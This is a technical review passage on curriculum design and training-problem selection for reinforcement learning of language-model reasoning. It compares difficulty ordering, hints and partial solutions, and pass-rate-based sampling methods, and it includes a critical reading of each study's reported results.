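Isolating the effect of order requires training on the same problems for the same number of steps and changing only their sequence. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (Mordig, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) did this with synthetic reasoning problems and six models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters. It compared random sampling with easy-to-hard, hard-to-easy and mixed schedules, and tested the models on problems harder than any in training.

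Two of the problem types are arithmetic word problems. In linear depth problems, each inference uses the result of the previous one. Difficulty is the number of inferences, and the models trained on 1 to 5. In part-whole problems, a single inference adds or subtracts many quantities. Difficulty is the number of quantities, and the models trained on 2 to 10. The table shows accuracy on harder problems before and after GRPO.

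| Model and problem type | Test difficulty | Before RL | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, linear depth | 10 | 5% | 60% | 63% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, linear depth | 11–18 | 3% | 27% | 28% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, linear depth | 11–18 | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, part-whole | 13 | 0% | 85% | 84% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, part-whole | 16–19 | 0% | 53% | 52% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, part-whole | 16–19 | 10% | 87% | 85% |

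The order of the training problems made almost no difference. The other schedules gave similar results, as did logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth.

The same table is strong evidence that training on easier problems helps. The one-billion-parameter Llama model went from about 0% to 85% on part-whole problems with 13 quantities, although it had never trained on problems with more than 10. Some of the gain may come from learning the required answer format, since the model's accuracy before RL was only 59% even on the easiest part-whole problems. The zeros come from single attempts, so they don't show that the model would still fail if given many attempts at each problem.

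Mordig and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge the practical usefulness of curricula. But they tested training order where it was least needed. Before RL, the same Llama model solved 39% of the hardest linear-depth training problems and 4% of the hardest part-whole ones. Even at 4%, a group of 8 rollouts has a 28% chance of containing a success. The model could therefore learn from every difficulty level from the start, without first mastering the easier ones. Mordig and colleagues also note that a curriculum might speed up learning without changing the final accuracy, which was what they compared.

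Ding and Ye (2026), in *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics*, found that the best schedule depends on the task. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Sudoku, iGSM (synthetic math problems) and KodCode (programming problems). Their mixed schedule goes from easy to hard but draws half of each stage's problems at random from all difficulty levels.

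| Task | Easy to hard | Mixed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 20.5% | 19.0% | 16.4% |
| iGSM | 35.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% |
| KodCode | 58.0% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

They explain the pattern with a measure called relative transfer. If g_i and g_j are the gradients on difficulty levels i and j, the relative transfer from j to i is

⟨g_i, g_j⟩ / ⟨g_i, g_i⟩.

A value of 0.4 means a small training step on level j improves level i by 40% as much as an equal step on level i. A negative value means training on level j makes level i worse. In Sudoku, training on the hardest level kept improving the easier ones, so the model could end training on hard puzzles without losing its earlier skills. Transfer was much weaker in iGSM and KodCode, where a model that ends training on only the hardest level may lose some of its ability on the others.

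The strong transfer in Sudoku is thus from hard problems to easy ones, the opposite of what a curriculum needs to make hard problems reachable. The main experiments also used supervised fine-tuning, which gives the model a worked solution to every hard problem. The model can learn from these solutions even if it could not have solved the problems itself, so the results mostly concern what it retains.

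In RL, the gradient on a problem is proportional to its pass rate, so relative transfer also depends on the ratio of the two problems' pass rates. Suppose an easy problem has a pass rate of 0.5 and a hard one has 0.001, and the average directions of their correct responses have equal length and an overlap of 0.1, where 1 would mean identical directions. The relative transfer is then 0.1 × 0.5/0.001 = 50, meaning that a step on the easy problem helps the hard one 50 times as much as a step on the hard one itself. With supervised gradients of equal size and the same overlap, the ratio would be only 0.1, so supervised experiments are a poor guide to how much easier problems can help in RL.

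Ordering problems by difficulty could still save compute in RL. Suppose that only one of seven difficulty levels provides a useful signal at any time, because the model has mastered the levels below it and can't yet solve those above. About a seventh of the rollouts would then be useful with random sampling, and nearly all of them could be with a perfectly timed schedule. This sevenfold saving is valuable but much smaller than the exponential savings that the theories predict from easier problems. A schedule that moves on too early could lose even this saving by giving the model problems it can't yet solve, so it needs a reliable rule for choosing the next problems.

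### When easier problems get in the way

Easier problems can also slow progress on harder ones, an effect known as interference. One form comes from the size of the gradients. Take a solvable problem A with a pass rate of 0.5 and a nearly unsolved problem B with a pass rate of 0.001. Let s_A and s_B again be the average directions towards correct responses, both with length 1. In ordinary RL, a step of size η on the sum of the two gradients changes B's pass rate by approximately

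change in log p_B ≈ η (0.5 ⟨s_A, s_B⟩ + 0.001).

The second term is the contribution from training on B itself. If the overlap ⟨s_A, s_B⟩ is below −0.002, the first term outweighs the second, and the model becomes less likely to solve B even though it is training on B. With 99 solvable problems for each problem like B, an average overlap of −0.00002 is enough to cause this.

GRPO gives rare successes more weight, which makes B's own term harder to outweigh. In very large groups, with one problem of each kind, the overlap would have to be below about −0.03 to outweigh it. Small groups protect B less, because most of them contain no success on B, which makes B's own term zero.

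Solvable problems can also stall learning through the responses they reinforce, as the key did in the key-and-hammer games. Later in training, the main problem is wasted sampling, because groups in which every rollout solves A use compute that could have gone to B.

The theory of mixed lengths leaves out harmful interference. It assumes that raising the score of the correct move helps at every length, so training on short problems never makes long ones harder, although a large gap can delay progress. Real problems can conflict, as the unrelated easy and hard problems in *POPE* do. Leaving out all the easy problems would remove the conflict, but the model would then have to learn B only from B's own successes, one in every thousand rollouts.

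## What help makes an unsolved problem learnable?

Training on easier problems helps with a hard one only if they teach something it requires, and it can also make the hard one more difficult to learn. A more direct approach is to make the hard problem itself temporarily easier, so that the model solves it often enough to learn through RL. The correct answer stays the same, so the same verifier still works.

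Trainers can start the model partway through a known solution, put a hint in the prompt, change the format of the answer, or first train the model on a few worked solutions. All four usually add information the model did not find itself, which makes it harder to tell what RL contributed.

### Starting near the end of a solution

A reverse curriculum starts the learner close to the goal and moves the starting point back as the learner improves. Florensa and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots this way. Salimans and Chen (2018) applied the idea to Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player must make many correct moves before scoring anything. Their agent started near the end of a single recorded demonstration and moved to earlier starting points only after it had learned to finish the game from there.

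*Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models. This version requires a correct worked solution for each training problem.

1. Choose about five or six starting points in the solution, either at line breaks or at even intervals.
2. Give the model the problem and everything up to the last starting point, let it finish, and reward a correct answer.
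3. When the model has learned to finish from there, move back to the previous starting point.
4. Continue until the model starts from the problem alone.

At each stage the model has only one new part to learn, because it can already do the rest. Learning time should then grow in proportion to the number of steps instead of exponentially, as in the reasoning trees analysed earlier.

Moving through the stages in order worked only slightly better than ordinary RL. Performance dropped whenever a new stage began, possibly because the model had overfitted to the short completions of the previous stage. The final version of the method, R3, mixes all the starting points throughout training. With Llama2-7B, it beat ordinary RL by an average of 4.1 points on eight reasoning tasks. As in Mordig and colleagues' experiments, including easier cases seems to have mattered more than presenting them in order.

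These results concern average accuracy rather than problems the model could not solve. All the RL runs also began with supervised training on worked solutions, so the model had some ability on the tasks before RL.

### A partial solution in the prompt

*POPE* (privileged on-policy exploration) uses the beginning of a human-written solution as a hint. Qu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed in all 128 rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens each.

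1. Cut the human solution to each problem at several evenly spaced points.
2. Find the shortest opening from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, pick a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Put this opening in the prompt, with an instruction to study it and continue from where it stops.
4. Run GRPO on equal numbers of prompts with and without the hint.

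Each problem keeps the same hint throughout training. The update covers only the tokens that the model generates, so the model is never trained to reproduce the human-written text.

The table shows results without hints. HMMT is the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, whose problems were not part of the training set.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
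|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Ordinary RL on hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| *POPE* on hard problems | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| Ordinary RL, with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| *POPE*, with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |

The base model's 7.4% shows that it failed some of these problems by chance during selection. Ordinary RL raised pass@16 to 32.9% without hints, and hints added another 9.6 points. Ordinary RL looked much weaker in the exploration experiments described earlier, but those evaluations allowed fewer attempts and shorter responses. The models were trained on these same hard problems, so the clearest sign that hints help on other problems is that training with them beat ordinary RL by 6.8 points on HMMT.

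Hints made the largest difference when the training set also contained many easy problems. Adding 1,000 easy problems cut ordinary RL's pass@1 on the hard set from 13.6% to 2.2%, but barely affected *POPE*, which uses hints. With hints, the model solves some of the hard problems early in training, so the easy problems no longer supply nearly all of the gradient.

Other methods identify during training which problems need help. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) first runs a full pass without hints, then reveals a fixed fraction of the reference solution only for problems on which every rollout failed. *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) uses either five levels of hints or growing portions of the solution. When the prompt contains the whole solution, the model's task is to check it.

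*Learning from Unreachable Rewards* (2026) measured how much hints increase the number of groups that RL can learn from, but in product recommendation, not mathematics. At the end of training without hints, 55% of groups on one dataset and 63% on another had identical rewards and therefore no gradient. Hints lowered these shares to 12% and 17%. These figures measure only how often RL gets a signal, and a signal from hinted problems may not improve performance without hints.

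### Multiple choice and partly hidden answers

Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Cog-DRIFT*, make a problem easier without revealing any of the reasoning.

1. Rewrite each problem in three easier formats, with four answer options, with ten options, and with some digits of the answer filled in. If the answer is 101, the prompt might show a 1 followed by two blanks.
2. Start every problem in the four-option format, and require the model to write out the answer itself, not just the letter of an option.
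3. Run GRPO, and move a problem to the next format once at least half of its rollouts are correct.
4. Finish with the original open question.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct were both trained on problems that Qwen could not solve in 64 attempts. "Unsolved" therefore means unsolved by Qwen, even in the Llama experiments.

Many of the problems were incomplete, referred to a missing figure, or had wrong reference answers. Of 8,922 unsolved problems, the stronger model GPT-5.4 classified 5,922 as complete and answerable. Its majority answer matched the reference on only 958, and Chen, Prasad and colleagues trained on those. Some of the rejected problems may have been valid but too hard for GPT-5.4. Still, a set of unsolved problems can contain many that no training method should be expected to solve, and a wrong reference answer would reward the wrong solution.

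On BigMath-Hard, a set of problems that met the same 64-attempt definition, Qwen's pass@1 rose from zero to 6.4% with ordinary GRPO and to 10.1% with *Cog-DRIFT*. Llama's stayed at zero with ordinary GRPO but reached 8.6% with *Cog-DRIFT*. The Llama result is stronger evidence that the easier formats mattered, because ordinary GRPO made no progress.

Multiple choice also makes it easier to earn a reward by luck. Before training, accuracy in the four-option format was 33.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. If each rollout either solved the problem or guessed at random, about 12% of rollouts solved it, and about two-thirds of the correct answers were guesses. With 8 rollouts, a model that only guessed would have an 11% chance of getting at least half of them right and moving on to ten options. With ten options, its chance of moving on again would be 0.5%, so the harder formats help filter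 out guessing.

At k = 128, the trained Qwen model solved one more problem than its base model on each of AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, which have 30 problems each, and four more of the 198 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These differences are too small to establish that the method expanded the range of problems the model can solve outside its training set.

### Worked solutions before RL

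Supervised training can give a model its first successes before RL begins, but human solutions are not always good examples to imitate because they often leave out steps and differ from the way the model normally reasons. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore use the human solution to help the model write its own. They tested this method, ReGFT, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the 4,428 problems of Omni-MATH.

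1. Sample solutions without help, and select the problems that the model solves in fewer than 25% of 16 attempts.
2. Sample more solutions with the first 80% of the human solution's sentences as a hint, and ask the model to derive the answer itself.
3. Fine-tune the model on the correct responses to these problems, including those written without help.
4. Run RL, using a variant of GRPO called DAPO.

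The selection includes some problems that the model sometimes solves without help, so not all of them are unsolved. In a separate test with 64 attempts per condition, the model solved 5.85% of all Omni-MATH problems only with a hint and 3.61% only without one. Both figures are partly due to luck, so the 5.85% overstates how many problems the hints made solvable.

Even with most of the human solution in the prompt, the model failed to solve about 29% of the problems. Wu, Li and colleagues suggest that the model could not follow some of the more advanced arguments, and that the verifier rejected some correct answers to proof-style questions.

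With 64 rollouts per problem, ordinary RL reached a pass@1 of 67.1% on AIME 2024, 60.5% on AIME 2025 and 39.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder set of 100 problems. RL after ReGFT reached 70.0%, 61.6% and 40.3%, a small gain on every benchmark of between 0.5 and 2.9 points. Fine-tuning only on the model's own unaided successes before RL gave slightly lower scores than ReGFT on all three.

Cai and colleagues instead fine-tune on very few solutions, written by a stronger model called the teacher. Their method, boundary-aware curriculum RL, repeats three stages.

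1. Make 256 attempts at each training problem and record when the first success comes. "Frontier" problems need 33 to 256 attempts, and "Beyond" problems remain unsolved after 256.
2. Choose between 20 and 43 problems from these two groups, get a worked solution to each from the teacher, and fine-tune the model on them.
3. Run GRPO on a range of difficulties that includes the unsolved problems but usually also enough solvable ones to provide a signal.

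They ran three rounds with each of five models that had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Averaged over the models and three mathematics benchmarks, pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR ended 0.5 points below them. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 77 of 113 unsolved training problems became solvable within 256 attempts, and 9 others stopped being solvable. For Qwen2.5-7B, 21 of 61 became solvable and 11 others stopped being solvable.

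Several details make the 9.8-point figure uncertain. The DeepSeek model, though designed for long reasoning, began with a pass@1 of only 15.2% on MATH500, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with 49.8%. A short response limit could cause such a low score. If it did, some of the gain might come from learning to finish within the limit. Cai and colleagues do not state the limit or name the teacher. They also report that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 86 benchmark problems unsolved before training, but their percentages work out to about 53.

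### Why success with help can carry over

Suppose a problem requires a key idea and then a long argument that uses it. The base model finds the idea in 1% of rollouts and completes the argument in 1% of those, so its pass rate is 0.01%. With a hint that supplies the idea, the pass rate rises to 1%, and about one in seven groups of 16 rollouts contains a success. RL can then improve the model's ability to complete the argument.

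If this practice raises the completion rate to 60%, the pass rate without the hint rises to 0.6%, even if the model is no better at finding the idea. About one group in 11 then contains a success without help, up from one in 625. Training on those successes reinforces the whole solution, including finding the idea. This is a good reason to train on prompts with and without hints together, as *POPE* does.

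If the model almost never finds the idea by itself, training with the hint must change how the model begins a solution without the hint, as well as improve the rest of the solution. Qu and colleagues think this can happen because reasoning models often go back, check earlier steps and restate them. A rollout that starts from a hint can therefore include reasoning that the model might also produce near the start of an attempt without one.

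They tested this by changing the instruction in the prompt to forbid the model from repeating, paraphrasing or referring to any part of the hint. Training with this instruction raised success on problems with hints but lowered pass@32 on the same problems without them. This supports their explanation and shows that a higher reward during training with hints can accompany worse transfer.

In a more direct test, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (*Reuse your FLOPs*, 2026) trained a model only on problems that came with the beginning of a correct solution, then tested it on the same problems without that beginning. The model improved substantially on these original problems, an effect they call back-generalization. Back-generalization, like other transfer, depends on shared parameters.

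The model's later solutions often used different strategies from the supplied beginnings, so it had not simply memorised them. On five example problems, the base model's success rate stayed near zero as the supplied beginning grew longer, then jumped once it included a key idea, such as a particular lemma.

It is less clear how far the benefit spreads to other problems. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with two versions that used hints, either pseudocode or the name of the key algorithm. It compared the models when each had reached about 60% success on its training problems. Models trained with hints reached that level faster, and all versions did about equally well on close variants of the training problems, but the models trained with hints did worse on more distant problems. Zhu and Han's held-out results were more favourable to hints, but they compared models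 at the end of training instead of at equal success on the training problems.

Another way to encourage unaided success is to remove the hint before the update. *Beacon* (2026) does this with models that use tools to reason about images. The model generates rollouts with a hint, but the trainer computes the update as if the model had seen only the original problem. Successful responses therefore become more likely without the hint. However, this resembles supervised training on text that the unaided model would rarely write.

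### Who deserves the credit?

If a model solves a problem after training with help, RL may have extended its abilities, or it may only have consolidated what a person or a stronger model supplied. To tell which happened, an experiment needs a control model that gets the same information through supervised training alone. The table shows the comparisons closest to this design.

| Study and measure | Base model | Supervised training | Ordinary RL | RL with help |
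|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues, pass@16 on hard training problems | 7.4% | 12.4% or 24.5% | 32.9% | 42.5% |
| Chen, Prasad and colleagues, Llama pass@1 on BigMath-Hard | 0% | 2.5% | 0% | 8.6% |
| Wu, Li and colleagues, pass@1 on AIME 2025 | 46.7% | 47.8% | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| Cai and colleagues, average pass@256 | 49.0% | Not tested | 48.5% | 58.8% |

In the first row, 12.4% comes from training on full human solutions and 24.5% from training on the hint followed by the model's own successful completion. It is unclear whether these figures include later RL, because Qu and colleagues introduce them as results of supervised training followed by RL but discuss them as results of supervised training alone. In a separate test, they ran RL after the hint-based supervised training, and this made hardly any more problems solvable than ordinary RL did.

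The first and third rows suggest that much of the improvement came from RL. Imitating human solutions helped far less than using parts of them as hints, so the information in the solutions was not enough by itself. In the ReGFT experiments, supervised training added about one point on AIME 2025, and the RL that followed added nearly 14. But ordinary RL achieved almost all of that gain without reference solutions, so this result is better evidence of RL's value than of what makes unsolved problems learnable.

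*Cog-DRIFT* has evidence for both sides. On BigMath-Hard, RL with the easier formats did better than both ordinary RL and supervised training on successful responses. On another benchmark, OmniMATH-Hard, Qwen reached 18.4% with supervised training on a mixture of formats and 18.6% with the full RL method. The reformatted problems, rather than RL, seem to account for nearly all of the gain there.

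The case for consolidation is strongest for boundary-aware curriculum RL, because its teacher supplies complete solutions and there is no control with fine-tuning alone. Yue and colleagues' experiments with a distilled model had already shown that learning from a teacher's solutions can expand what a model solves. The teacher supplies only 20 to 43 solutions per round, but Qu's experiments with string operations showed that as few as 100 examples can determine whether later RL succeeds. Without a fine-tuning-only control, the 9.8-point gain can be attributed only to the combination of fine-tuning and RL.

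The value of supervised training also depends on the starting model. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to compare supervised training with published methods that mix worked solutions into RL. Supervised training alone averaged 33.9% on the benchmarks, 12.4 points above the best mixed method. One of these methods, LUFFY, barely improved its training reward over 500 steps. Supervised training gave poor results in *POPE*, but the starting models differed. Llama began with almost no reward and had basic mathematical reasoning to learn, while Qwen3-4B-Instruct already reasoned well in its own style, which imitating human solutions could disrupt.

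*Reuse your FLOPs* uses no outside solutions. Setlur and colleagues sampled a distilled version of Llama-3.1-8B on each hard problem until it succeeded once, then used the beginnings of that solution in training. Compared with supervised training on the same solutions followed by RL, their method reached the same training reward with half the compute, counting the compute used to find the solutions, and ended with more than three times the accuracy on the original training problems. Because both methods had the same solutions, the difference came from how training used them.

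This is also a clear case of sharpening at a large budget, because the base model had solved every problem before training began. Setlur and colleagues prove that the number of updates their method needs depends only on the logarithm of the number of attempts in the initial search. Starting from partial solutions therefore makes a rare success far more useful but does not shorten the initial search.

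The other methods avoid that search by relying on existing knowledge. *POPE* and ReGFT need a human solution, boundary-aware curriculum RL needs a capable teacher, and *Cog-DRIFT* needs at least the correct answer. For a problem that nobody has solved, the trainer has none of these. Help on other problems is then useful only if what the model learns from them transfers. The evidence for such transfer comes from problems that received no help in training, such as the HMMT problems and the 22 that Zhu and Han held out.

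## How can the next training problem be chosen automatically?

A fixed curriculum can move on too early or too late, because its designer has to guess how fast the model will learn. Automatic methods use measurements taken during training to choose problems. Each method needs a substitute measure, because nobody can directly measure how much the model will learn from a problem.

### From starting small to selection by regret

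Elman (1993) found that a small recurrent network learned the grammar of complex sentences only if training began with simple sentences or with a restricted memory. Bengio and colleagues (2009) named the approach curriculum learning and argued that easy examples give the optimizer a smoother path. In both cases, people decided beforehand which examples were easy and when to add harder ones.

In 2017, Graves et al. and Matiisen et al. used algorithms that treated the choice of the next task as a multi-armed bandit problem, like choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each task is a machine, and the payout is learning progress, or how much the learner has recently improved. Matiisen et al. used the absolute value of the slope of the learner's score, so their method also returned to tasks that the learner was forgetting.

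OpenAI's automatic domain randomization (2019), which helped train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, varied physical properties of the simulated environment, such as the cube's size. It widened a property's range when the policy did well at the edge of the range and narrowed it when the policy did badly there.

Dennis and colleagues (2020) selected environments by regret, the gap between the learner's score and the best possible score. The best score is usually unknown, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' scores instead. Prioritized Level Replay, by Jiang and colleagues (2021), returns most often to game levels where the learner's predictions of reward were most wrong, on the assumption that the learner has more to learn from them.

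A 2020 survey by Narvekar and colleagues divides curriculum design into generating tasks, sequencing them and transferring knowledge between them. Another survey from that year, by Portelas and colleagues, classifies automatic methods partly by the quantity they maximise, such as intermediate difficulty or learning progress. Most recent methods for language models use intermediate difficulty. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) places curricula under exploration, alongside sampling temperature and entropy bonuses.

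### Why many methods favour problems solved half the time

A reward of 1 or 0 equals its own square, so the average squared reward is also the pass rate p. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

variance = p − p² = p(1 − p).

The quantity p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on a problem, is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the model always fails or always succeeds.

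Variance matters because GRPO learns from differences between rollouts. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, calculate the average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign. In a large group, a success has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a failure has −p/√(p(1 − p)). Weighting the sizes by p and 1 − p gives

average |A| = 2√(p(1 − p)),

which also peaks at 0.5. *SPEED-RL* makes a related argument about noise. According to *SPEED-RL* (2025), random variation dominates the estimated gradient when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1.

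These arguments favour a broad middle range of pass rates more than exactly 0.5. A group of 8 attempts is almost as likely to contain both successes and failures at a pass rate of 0.3 (94%) as at 0.5 (99%). *ThinkPrior* (Sha, Zhai and Zhao, 2026) proves that all such mixed groups have the same sum of squared advantages if GRPO divides exactly by the sample standard deviation. By that measure, moving from 0.3 to 0.5 gains very little.

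Errors in estimating pass rates are a practical reason to choose problems with a predicted pass rate near 0.5. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) introduces MoPPS, which predicts each problem's pass rate from past results. On Countdown, targets of 0.3 and 0.7 both gave worse results than 0.5. MoPPS selected too many problems that the model could not solve when the target was 0.3, and too many that it always solved when the target was 0.7.

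Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, give a more formal argument that is less convincing. For training with a KL penalty of strength β, they define learnability as the divergence between the initial model and the best policy. They claim that this is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), but their exact formula for it is

ln(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β.

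At p = 0.5 and β = 0.1, this formula gives 4.3, while the claimed minimum is 12.5. The formula peaks near a pass rate of 0.5 only when the penalty is very strong. At β = 0.1, it peaks at about 0.1. The divergence also measures how far the model has to move, which doesn't reliably predict how fast it can learn from sampled rollouts.

The best target pass rate, p, may also depend on the goal. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026), an unreviewed preprint, derives a criterion for pass@k that equals 2√(p(1 − p)) times the pass@k weight, k(1 − p)^(k−1). It peaks at p = 1/(2k), which is 0.5 for pass@1 but only about 0.03 for pass@16. A trainer who wants to expand what the model can solve may therefore prefer harder problems. However, at a pass rate of 0.03, only about 22% of groups of 8 attempts would contain a success.

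### When variance and learning progress disagree

The table compares the two criteria on five invented sets of problems. Every problem in a set has the same pass rate.

| Set | Pass rate 50 steps ago | Pass rate now | Variance now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 points |
| B | 10% | 20% | 0.16 | +10 points |
| C | 80% | 70% | 0.21 | −10 points |
| D | 95% | 96% | 0.04 | +1 point |
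| E | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 points |

Set A has the highest priority under the variance criterion, while B has the highest under learning progress. Set A might consist of yes-or-no questions that the model answers by guessing. Half of its rollouts succeed, so GRPO keeps updating the model without improving it. Matiisen and colleagues' absolute slope would give C the same priority as B, because the model's success rate on C is falling as fast as its success rate on B is rising.

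However, learning progress is harder to measure than variance, which needs only a rough estimate of the current pass rate. With 64 rollouts per measurement, the estimated gain on B has a standard error of about 6 points, so a real gain of 10 points would be hard to distinguish from no gain. Measuring progress over whole categories reduces the noise. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) groups problems by their number of reasoning steps and uses a bandit algorithm to choose the groups that most improve validation accuracy, though the validation rollouts require extra compute.

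### Filtering by pass rate

Bae and colleagues' method measures difficulty with the same rollouts that it uses for training.

1. Take problems from the training set, starting with those the run has tried least often.
2. Generate 16 rollouts for each problem and calculate the share that are correct.
3. Keep the problem if this share lies between two thresholds, such as 0.3 and 0.7. Otherwise, discard its rollouts.
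4. Continue until the batch contains 16 problems, then run GRPO on it.

DAPO, the GRPO variant used in the ReGFT experiments, includes a looser filter called dynamic sampling. It discards only groups in which all rewards are equal and draws new problems to replace them.

Bae and colleagues report that a three-billion-parameter model averaged 26.3% on five mathematics benchmarks with plain GRPO, 27.3% when they discarded only uniform groups, and 30.1% with thresholds of 0.3 and 0.7. For a seven-billion-parameter model, the averages were 39.6%, 39.9% and 41.8%, respectively.

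Some of the differences are probably noise. Discarding only the groups in which every rollout failed gave the smaller model an average of 24.9%, below plain GRPO, even though those groups contain no signal about correctness. The runs also had small rewards for format and language. The smaller model's AIME scores moved in steps of 3.3 points, or one problem out of 30.

The filtered runs also generated more rollouts per step. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, the model passed plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half as many steps, but filling each batch required so many rollouts that training took longer overall. Runs with less strict filters passed that score in less wall-clock time than plain GRPO, which is better evidence of a saving than a lower step count.

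Researchers also disagree about how dynamic sampling affects learning on hard problems. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) argues that it strengthens the penalty on wrong answers much more than the reward for right ones. At a pass rate of 0.01 with groups of 16, only about 14% of wrong answers share a group with a success, and the others have an advantage of zero. Dynamic sampling removes those zeros, which makes the average penalty about seven times as large. But it also removes most of the wrong answers, so their total effect relative to the right answers stays the same. Okonkwo and colleagues likewise conclude that dynamic sampling only rescales the expected update.

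### Learning which problems to sample

Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC), from Chen and colleagues, learns how to sample training problems as RL proceeds. The trainer first divides the problems into categories, such as difficulty levels, and sets the score Q(c) of each category c to zero. Each training step then works as follows.

1. Choose a category for each place in the batch, with probability proportional to e^(Q(c)/τ), where τ is a temperature.
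2. Choose a problem at random from that category.
3. Generate rollouts and update the model with GRPO.
4. Calculate the average absolute advantage in each sampled category, r(c).
5. Replace Q(c) with α r(c) + (1 − α) Q(c), where α determines how quickly old results lose influence.

Suppose one category has a pass rate of 0.5 on every problem and another has 0.05. Their average absolute advantages are about 1 and 0.44. Once the scores settle at these values, a sampler with a temperature of 0.5 chooses the first category about three times as often as the second.

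Using advantages avoids an error that could come from using a category's average pass rate. If the model always solves half of a category's problems and never solves the rest, the average pass rate is 50%, but all attempts in each group get the same reward. The average absolute advantage is then zero, so SEC correctly gives the category a low score.

SEC calculates its scores from the training rollouts, so it needs no extra rollouts to measure difficulty. Chen and colleagues compared SEC with random sampling on Qwen2.5 models. For the puzzle tasks, they trained on three difficulty levels and held out a fourth, harder level for testing. In Zebra puzzles, the model uses clues to match people or houses to properties, and in ARC-1D it has to find the rule behind sequences of numbers.

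| Test | 3B, random | 3B, SEC | 7B, random | 7B, SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, hardest level | 47.9% | 54.2% | 56.6% | 55.5% |
| Zebra puzzles, hardest level | 28.5% | 34.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| ARC-1D, hardest level | 31.3% | 38.1% | 43.6% | 41.8% |
| MATH500 | 66.8% | 67.2% | 77.4% | 76.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 10.0% | 13.8% | 17.5% |

The smaller model gained 6 to 7 points on puzzles harder than any in training, so better problem selection apparently improved transfer. The larger model gained on some tests and lost on others. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already learn from harder problems and needs less guidance. The AIME gains are uncertain because the smaller model gave just six more correct answers in 240 attempts.

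SEC can also balance different kinds of tasks by treating each combination of puzzle and difficulty as a separate category. When the smaller model was trained on all three puzzles together, its accuracy on the hardest ARC-1D level was 32.7% with SEC and 25.1% with random sampling.

### Counting every rollout

Sha and colleagues compared several selectors and counted discarded rollouts. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 60 steps on 250 problems and averaged three runs per method. Uniform sampling used 64 rollouts per step, while dynamic sampling needed about 138 to fill the same batch with mixed groups.

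ThinkPrior estimates difficulty before RL begins. A three-billion-parameter model attempts each problem 16 times, and its success rate serves as the first estimate of the larger model's pass rate. The method then ranks problems by the expected chance that a group of attempts will include both successes and failures, taking the uncertainty of the estimate into account. With groups of 8, this chance is 99% for a problem with a known pass rate of 0.5. It is only 78% for a problem whose pass rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, although the expected pass rate is also 0.5. The method then updates its estimates with results from training.

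*CuSearch* (2026) tested selection on search tasks with a fixed budget of 192 rollouts per step. Okonkwo and colleagues compared selectors on six mathematics benchmarks after equal numbers of updates.

| Study | Selection method | Rollouts, relative to uniform sampling | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sha and colleagues, MATH500 | Dynamic sampling | 2.2 times | +6.0 points |
| Sha and colleagues, MATH500 | MoPPS | Equal | +1.6 points |
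| Sha and colleagues, MATH500 | GRESO, which skips problems with uniform past results | Equal | −2.0 points |
| Sha and colleagues, MATH500 | ThinkPrior | Equal, plus 4,000 from the smaller model | +1.6 points |
| *CuSearch*, search tasks | Removing uniform groups | Equal | +5.9 points |
| Okonkwo and colleagues, 1.5B model | Dynamic sampling | 2.9 times | +1.7 points |
| Okonkwo and colleagues, 1.5B model | Six earlier predictive selectors | Equal | +0.3 to +1.5 points |

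Neither comparison of dynamic sampling includes a uniform-sampling run with as many rollouts, so some or all of the gain may come from the extra compute. *CuSearch* provides the strongest evidence for filtering at equal compute. However, its filter apparently removed groups whose rollouts all received the same reward and did not replace them. Those groups had no advantage signal anyway, so the gain may come from larger effective update steps rather than a better choice of problems.

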